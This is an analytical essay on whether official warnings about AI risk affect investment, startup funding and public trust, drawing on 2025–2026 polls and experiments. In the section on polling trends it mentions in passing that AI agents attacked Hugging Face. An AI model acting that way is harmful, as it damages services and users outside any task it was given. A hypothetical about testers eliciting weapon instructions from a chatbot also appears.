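AI-related shares fell on Monday 14 September 2026, after a weekend in which Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Their companies buy enormous amounts of computing power, so a slowdown would reduce chip sales even if no government passed a law. Trump also called the danger a hoax that day. The fall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of official warnings, since an official's speech doesn't directly reduce chip orders.

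Share prices can also fall because investors believe that AI works. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined how the share prices of a few dozen companies moved around news of AI's abilities in early 2026. After one such piece of news on 24 February, shares fell most in companies whose revenue depended on work that AI could speed up. The paper presents this as exploratory. But an investor who heard Burnham say that AI was improving quickly might sell shares in an outsourcing company without considering regulation.

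Startups have no daily share price to show how investors react to a warning. A funding round announced in October usually reflects terms negotiated weeks or months earlier, so the autumn's funding figures could not have shown much effect from the September warnings. Burnham's evidence to MPs was less than a week old in early December, which was also too recent to show much effect.

### Why American AI companies raise more

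Critics of European regulation often cite the large gap between American and European funding as proof that regulation reduces investment. HumanXAI (2026), using Crunchbase data, reported that startups worldwide raised $189 billion in February 2026, including $110 billion by OpenAI, $30 billion by Anthropic and $16 billion by the driverless-car company Waymo. European AI startups raised $21.8 billion in all of 2025, according to *State of AI in Europe* (2026), a report by the technology investor Prosus. The three American companies therefore raised about seven times as much in one month as all European AI startups had in the previous year.

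*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites an OECD figure of about $124 billion in venture investment for the United States, or 56% of the world total. The paper does not make clear whether this covers all startups or only those in AI.

Investment in European AI has been growing quickly. Prosus's figure of $21.8 billion was a record, up 58% from 2024. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) put AI's share of European venture capital at 27%, compared with nearly 50% worldwide in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, AI received 55% of European venture funding, according to Crunchbase figures in Stuart Hall's *Europe's VCs and Regulators Have More in Common Than They Think*.

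AI investment looks weaker in the EU alone than in Europe as a whole. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that AI venture capital in the 27 member states had not risen back above its 2021 level by 2025. If both figures are right, countries outside the EU, probably Britain above all, must account for much of the European record.

Funding for AI boomed while officials gave more and more warnings about it. The funding totals offer little support for Jensen Huang's claim that pessimism scares investors away, although they might have grown even faster without the warnings. The totals are also a poor measure of funding for small companies. In the first half of 2026, 38 companies that each raised more than $100 million took 73% of Europe's AI funding. If funding for every other AI startup in Europe had fallen by a quarter, the total would have fallen by only about 7%.

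Europe has less venture capital of every kind than the United States. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to the 2025 study by Jia and colleagues. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. A startup that needs $500 million for computing power needs investors of that size, and most of them are in the United States.

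We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap regulation could explain. If the GDPR had reduced the amount invested in the EU by 26% throughout the decade, which is much more than the research found, European venture investment would have averaged 0.27% of GDP without it. That would close about a seventh of the gap with America. Regulation could therefore have a large effect on European startups and still explain only a small part of America's lead.

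Some other explanations hold up better than others:

- Capital markets: Prosus argues that Europe's problem is capital and "friction", not innovation or talent, and wants pension funds to invest more in startups. It says that raising their venture allocation to 3% of their €13 trillion would release €100 billion. Since 3% of €13 trillion is €390 billion, this assumes that they already hold more than 2% in ventures, or else the estimate is much too low.
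- Market size: An American startup can sell to more than 300 million people in one language. A French one meets new languages, tax systems and employment laws at each border. Some of this friction is regulation, but it has nothing to do with fear of AI.
- Computing power and energy: HumanXAI notes that companies can plan a data centre in months, while permits for land and power can take years. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to train large models in Europe. It matters less to a startup that rents computing power from an American cloud company.
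- Talent: Britain's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that British universities produce more new companies and patents for their research money than American ones do. Yet British firms struggle to raise the money to grow, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*. A shortage of ideas is therefore a poor explanation, though Britain may have trouble keeping the people who have them.

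Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its companies also complain that they cannot raise large sums at home, so the Act cannot be the main cause of this problem in the EU. The GDPR could still be a cause, because Britain kept most of it after leaving the EU.

### What British founders asked for

Founders and technology companies made several public requests to Burnham in 2026, which give some idea of the obstacles they think they face. In July, just before he took office, more than 260 founders and technology leaders urged him to unlock investment and support innovation outside London, according to Prolific North's *Andy Burnham urged to 'back British tech'* (2026).

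On 28 September, six days after Burnham's speech to the United Nations, the British AI lab Cosine organised a letter asking for more than £20 billion over five years. The money would go on computing power, data centres, energy and government purchases of AI. Koopman's *'Resilience or reliance'* (2026) reports that the signatories included people from BT, Leonardo and other large companies. They also wanted a ten-year cross-party strategy so that companies could be more certain about investing. On the same day the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called the threat from AI "daunting".

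In October, founders of British AI startups including ElevenLabs and Synthesia asked for changes to employment restrictions that they said were holding back growth. Later that month the Treasury announced more than £600 million for AI, including money for startups and chip design. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, replied that Britain still had no strategy to coordinate its funds and risked becoming a "vassal state" dependent on foreign technology (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

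In these accounts, people asked Burnham for money, computing power, customers and the freedom to hire, and nobody asked him to stop warning about AI. This is some evidence that warnings were not a major obstacle, since anyone who had just lost a funding round because of a speech would have had good reason to mention it. But companies that want £20 billion from a prime minister are unlikely to begin by criticising his speeches, and many of the September signatories worked for large, established firms that do not depend on venture capital.

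The request for a ten-year strategy fits the better evidence from other countries. The managers in the American experiment cut their plans when reminded of laws whose meaning was unclear, and investors in European crypto companies put in more money once they knew the rules. If British startups are similar, several more years of warnings without a decision on legislation could harm them more than a mild law would.

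## Do warnings raise or lower public trust?

Burnham hopes that plain talk about the dangers of AI will give the public confidence, while critics such as Huang fear that pessimism will frighten people away from it. They could both be right, because "trust in AI" covers several things that polls often merge:

- Trust in AI systems: whether people expect a chatbot or a diagnostic tool to work properly and safely.
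- Trust in AI companies: whether people expect the firms to behave responsibly.
- Trust in government: whether people expect officials to regulate those firms competently.
- Willingness to use AI: whether people will use it, whatever they think of it.

Suppose a minister announces that government testers got a new chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, and that the company has agreed to fix the problem before release. A listener who had assumed this was impossible will probably trust chatbots less. But the listener has also learned that the government employs testers and acts on what they find, which is a reason to trust the government more. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may keep using it. If the minister had announced no remedy, the listener might have lost trust in the government as well.

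*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports, from 2023 survey data, that Americans who trusted the government to regulate AI tended to support regulation more, while those who trusted AI companies tended to support it less. This is a reason to measure the two kinds of trust separately, since averaging them into one score would hide both relationships.

Lower trust can also be the right result. If a tool gives wrong answers 20% of the time and its users think it does so 5% of the time, a warning that makes them check its work helps them. An experiment can measure whether a warning changes trust, but it usually can't show whether people's beliefs about the tool became more accurate.

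### Do stories about catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings like Burnham's will make people worry about losing control of AI and stop caring about biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

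The researchers randomly assigned people either to a control group that saw no headlines or to a group that saw five headlines, with short opening texts, on one topic. The topics were AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

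Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

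The three studies found little evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. In the first study, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The clearest sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction. It did not recur in the larger third study, where every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, including people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

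Warnings about catastrophe probably distract people little, if at all, from AI's current harms, at least in the minutes after they read the news. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But it is easier for a person to worry about both kinds of risk than for a ministry to work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of catastrophe distracts institutions, funders and regulators. This matters in practice because AISI moved away from work on bias in 2025.

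Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust. The second study measured support for AI governance, but the article does not report the results. They also did not use the headlines to test the effect of a warning from a prime minister.

### Risk against opportunity

Other experiments have measured support for regulation, trust or willingness to use AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text saying that AI saves energy, others read one saying that it uses as much energy as whole nations, and a control group read nothing.

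The control group's average support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies was about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. Reading the negative text raised support by about 5 points. The positive text lowered it by about 4, but that could have been chance. The negative text also reduced how much people said they would use AI in future, but had no clear effect on whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat or would pay for a chatbot. This may be because people who say they will use AI less don't have a particular use in mind.

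In an American experiment in May 2024, participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI for jobs, health, safety and education. On seven-point scales, the article on dangers reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation. Warnings seem to raise support for regulation more easily than positive coverage lowers it, perhaps because most people already want some regulation.

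The article on dangers also made people more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. That is a drawback for an official who wants the public to believe government scientists. However, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter that could not apply to the control group because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

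*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments that focused mainly on trust in AI itself. In the first, 862 people read one of two versions of an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

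That figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot in neutral terms. Some versions also called it precise and objective, or warm and empathetic. In those versions, the estimated difference in trust between readers of the progress and risk articles nearly disappeared, so a few reassuring words about the chatbot did about as much for trust as a more hopeful article. Each participant read either a progress article or a risk article, so the experiment can't show whether the risk article lowered trust or the progress article raised it.

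In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. This time the article's framing had no clear direct effect on trust. People who had read about risk were a little more afraid, and fear went with slightly lower trust, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. The two experiments used different articles, so the chatbot may not explain the different result. Still, people who can try a product plausibly rely less on what they read about it.

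The kind of risk matters too. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with Chinese internet users, who became least willing to accept generative AI when they read about losses to themselves, such as a lost job or leaked data. Reading about harm to society or ethical conflicts had smaller effects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise awareness of AI's risks, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children moved them most, and messages about extinction moved them least. Burnham's main subject, the loss of human control, is closer to extinction than to jobs or children.

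A longer argument can change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public talk and discussion at Harvard raised its median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and its initial estimate was already high, so it was hardly typical of the public.

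The public is also already wary of AI without warnings from ministers. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 American adults read short news texts about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. People trusted the AI advances less, with the largest gap in dating and the smallest in medicine, even though nobody had warned them about AI.

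### Who gives the warning

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the speaker, attributing the same text to either a scientist or a journalist. Only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, differed between the speakers. This is mild evidence that audiences don't weigh a speaker's expertise carefully. But neither speaker was a politician or the head of an AI company, and the public may see a larger gap between those two.

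A Chinese experiment from April 2026 comes closer. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post appeared to come from a government, scientists, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading it. The published description gives the design and the data but no findings. With about 106 people for each speaker, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between speakers, and Chinese reactions to a government warning might not apply in Britain.

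Like the builders' warnings in September, a comparison between a government and a company cannot separate experience of building AI from wealth and motives. No published experiment seems to have done so. One that did could work like this:

1. Everyone reads the same short warning that AI may soon improve itself without people. The researchers randomly attribute it to a minister who trained as a lawyer, a minister who used to build AI models, the head of an AI company, or a government tester.
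2. Half of each group then reads a critic's reply. For the lawyer, the critic says that the minister has never built AI. For the company head, the critic says that the company wants rules to hurt its rivals.
3. Participants rate their trust in AI systems, AI companies and government separately, along with their support for regulation. They answer again two weeks later.
4. The researchers offer everyone a free AI tool and record who uses it.

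The most important comparison is between the two ministers, who hold the same office and face the same voters. If people believed the minister who had built AI more, experience of building would matter to them in its own right. If they believed both equally until the critic raised the objection, they would find it persuasive but would not have thought of it themselves. To detect a small difference, of a fifth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 400 people for each of the eight versions, or 3,200 in all. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many.

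Surveys of whom people trust are a poor substitute for direct evidence, but they do not favour the people who build AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked 2,000 American adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its survey produced the same order as Navigator's.

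*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans rated AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. In a Chinese national survey, people who trusted scientists and the government saw less risk in AI, while people who trusted engineers tended to see more, possibly because engineers talk more openly about what goes wrong, though the survey cannot confirm this.

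These surveys asked mostly about who should make decisions. Someone might want regulators to decide and still think an engineer knows more about the danger. A critic could also accept these results and argue that the public is wrong. But a politician who points out that an official has never built AI may not win over voters, since many of them do not want builders in charge either.

### What people say about trust and rules

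In Pew surveys of AI experts and the public, published in April 2025, 62% of the more than 5,000 American adults surveyed had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Among the experts, the figures were 53% and 55%. The two groups differed far more on whether AI would benefit them personally. *Most Americans don't trust AI* reported that about three-quarters of the experts expected it to, compared with only a quarter of the public. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer survey in which experts were again more optimistic than the public.

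The experts distrusted the government slightly less than the public did. If technical ignorance were the main reason to distrust officials, we might expect the experts to distrust it more, because they can see that ignorance best. But the experts may have been thinking of specialist agencies while the public was thinking of Congress.

Most people say they want rules for AI, but how many do depends on the trade-off the question presents. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. That question didn't mention competition with other countries. A Politico poll in September 2026 raised the possibility of falling behind them. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI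 could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk losing the lead.

The alternatives a poll offers can matter just as much. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. It is therefore safe to conclude that a majority supports federal oversight, but the exact share depends as much on the wording as on public opinion.

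Polls later in 2026 had similar results. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In Navigator's poll, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025.

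British opinion seems similar. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which surveyed 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. A former teacher in Lancashire told the researchers that AI was "for those people up there, it's not for us". The same project tested ways to present regulation. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that only one, which described regulation as reining in the power of technology billionaires, united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. Burnham's warnings focus on losing control of machines rather than on billionaires, so they may not be the easiest way for him to win votes.

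Polls cannot separate the effect of official warnings on public concern about AI from the effects of other events at the time. Pew found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, when governments began to warn in earnest, but ChatGPT also became popular in that period. In surveys by the advocacy group Research!America, concern grew in every age group between 2020 and 2026, according to its *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts*. The six-point rise in Navigator's poll covers a year in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, builders gave their own warnings and many towns argued over data centres.

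### Democrats and Republicans

Before September 2026, Americans disagreed less about AI than about most political subjects. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). In June 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) described support for more regulation among both Democrats and Republicans.

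President Trump's 14 September post calling the danger a hoax could have changed this. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* explains that voters often adopt their leaders' views on new technologies. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, ran over the two days after the post, and Navigator published its poll five weeks later.

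| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 56% | 61% |

In the September poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure, so their opinion could still move either way. The parties differed more over China. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were more likely to put America's lead first.

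The changes between polls are weak evidence of how Trump's posts affected public trust. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on 15 September that voters in a poll by *The New York Times* and Siena trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats. Trump's posts may have contributed, but the pollsters used different questions and samples, and most of the interviews for the first poll probably took place before the posts. None of these polls asked the same people the same question before and after the posts, which would be the simplest way to measure their effect.

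By early November, most Americans still wanted more regulation of AI, and distrust of big technology companies crossed party lines, according to a University of Southern California survey reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026). Calling the danger a hoax had not yet persuaded most of the public that rules were unnecessary.

### Does regulation speed adoption?

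Supporters of regulation often say that rules will make people trust AI and therefore use it more. If so, a warning that led to a good rule would eventually produce more progress, which would answer the charge that officials offer fear in place of progress. The argument requires people to notice the rule, believe that somebody enforces it, trust AI more as a result, and then use AI in a way they otherwise would not have.

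The best-known support comes from surveys. In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 3,700 adults in 2025, and 38% named lack of trust as a barrier to using AI, more than named any other barrier. A reader could conclude that regulation would remove the lack of trust.

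But the Melbourne survey also found that 66% of people already used AI regularly, while 54% were not willing to trust it. Those groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people surveyed used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried while use increased.

Company figures, which record what people do rather than what they say they will do, also show people adopting AI despite their concerns. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed, at 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. A student with an essay due or an employee whose manager expects faster work can distrust a chatbot and still use it. *Beyond Risk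 Reduction* reports a similar finding from a national survey in China, where perceived risks did not put people off AI when its benefits were obvious to them.

Reassurance also did little in the one relevant experiment on government, conducted in Belgium in 2023. General information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in public AI projects, and their existing views of privacy, government and AI were better predictors, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The same review describes a Portuguese survey in which people named transparency and strong regulation as the most important sources of trust. People may believe that rules would reassure them but barely react when told about some. However, general information about ethics is much weaker than a law backed by inspectors and fines.

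Comparisons between countries do not settle whether warnings raise or lower public trust. A column in The Manila Times (2026) argues that technology companies need trust in government to succeed, and notes that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more excited about AI than Americans are and fairly trusting of their governments. But those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, including population age, news media and economic growth.

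It is also unclear whether trust leads people to use AI or using it makes them less afraid. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. Researchers who studied working-age people in Britain found that ChatGPT users came to see AI more favourably and were less likely to support government limits on it. If use produces trust, a government that wants both might do better to offer people useful AI tools than to introduce new rules.

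Regulation is more likely to increase adoption where people can easily refuse and a mistake would be serious. Patients can refuse to share their medical records, and Diffusion found the British public divided by only seven points over whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. With opinion that close, a credible safeguard could decide the outcome. The American voters who dropped their support for a data-centre ban once safeguards were on offer faced a similar choice, since they were deciding whether to accept something in their area rather than whether to use a chatbot at work.

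Researchers could properly test the claim that regulation builds trust once the European Union's delayed rules on AI that screens job applicants apply. If the claim is right, Europeans should become more willing to apply for jobs through such systems, relative to applicants in countries without similar rules. Researchers could measure this by counting completed applications instead of asking people how much they trust the systems.
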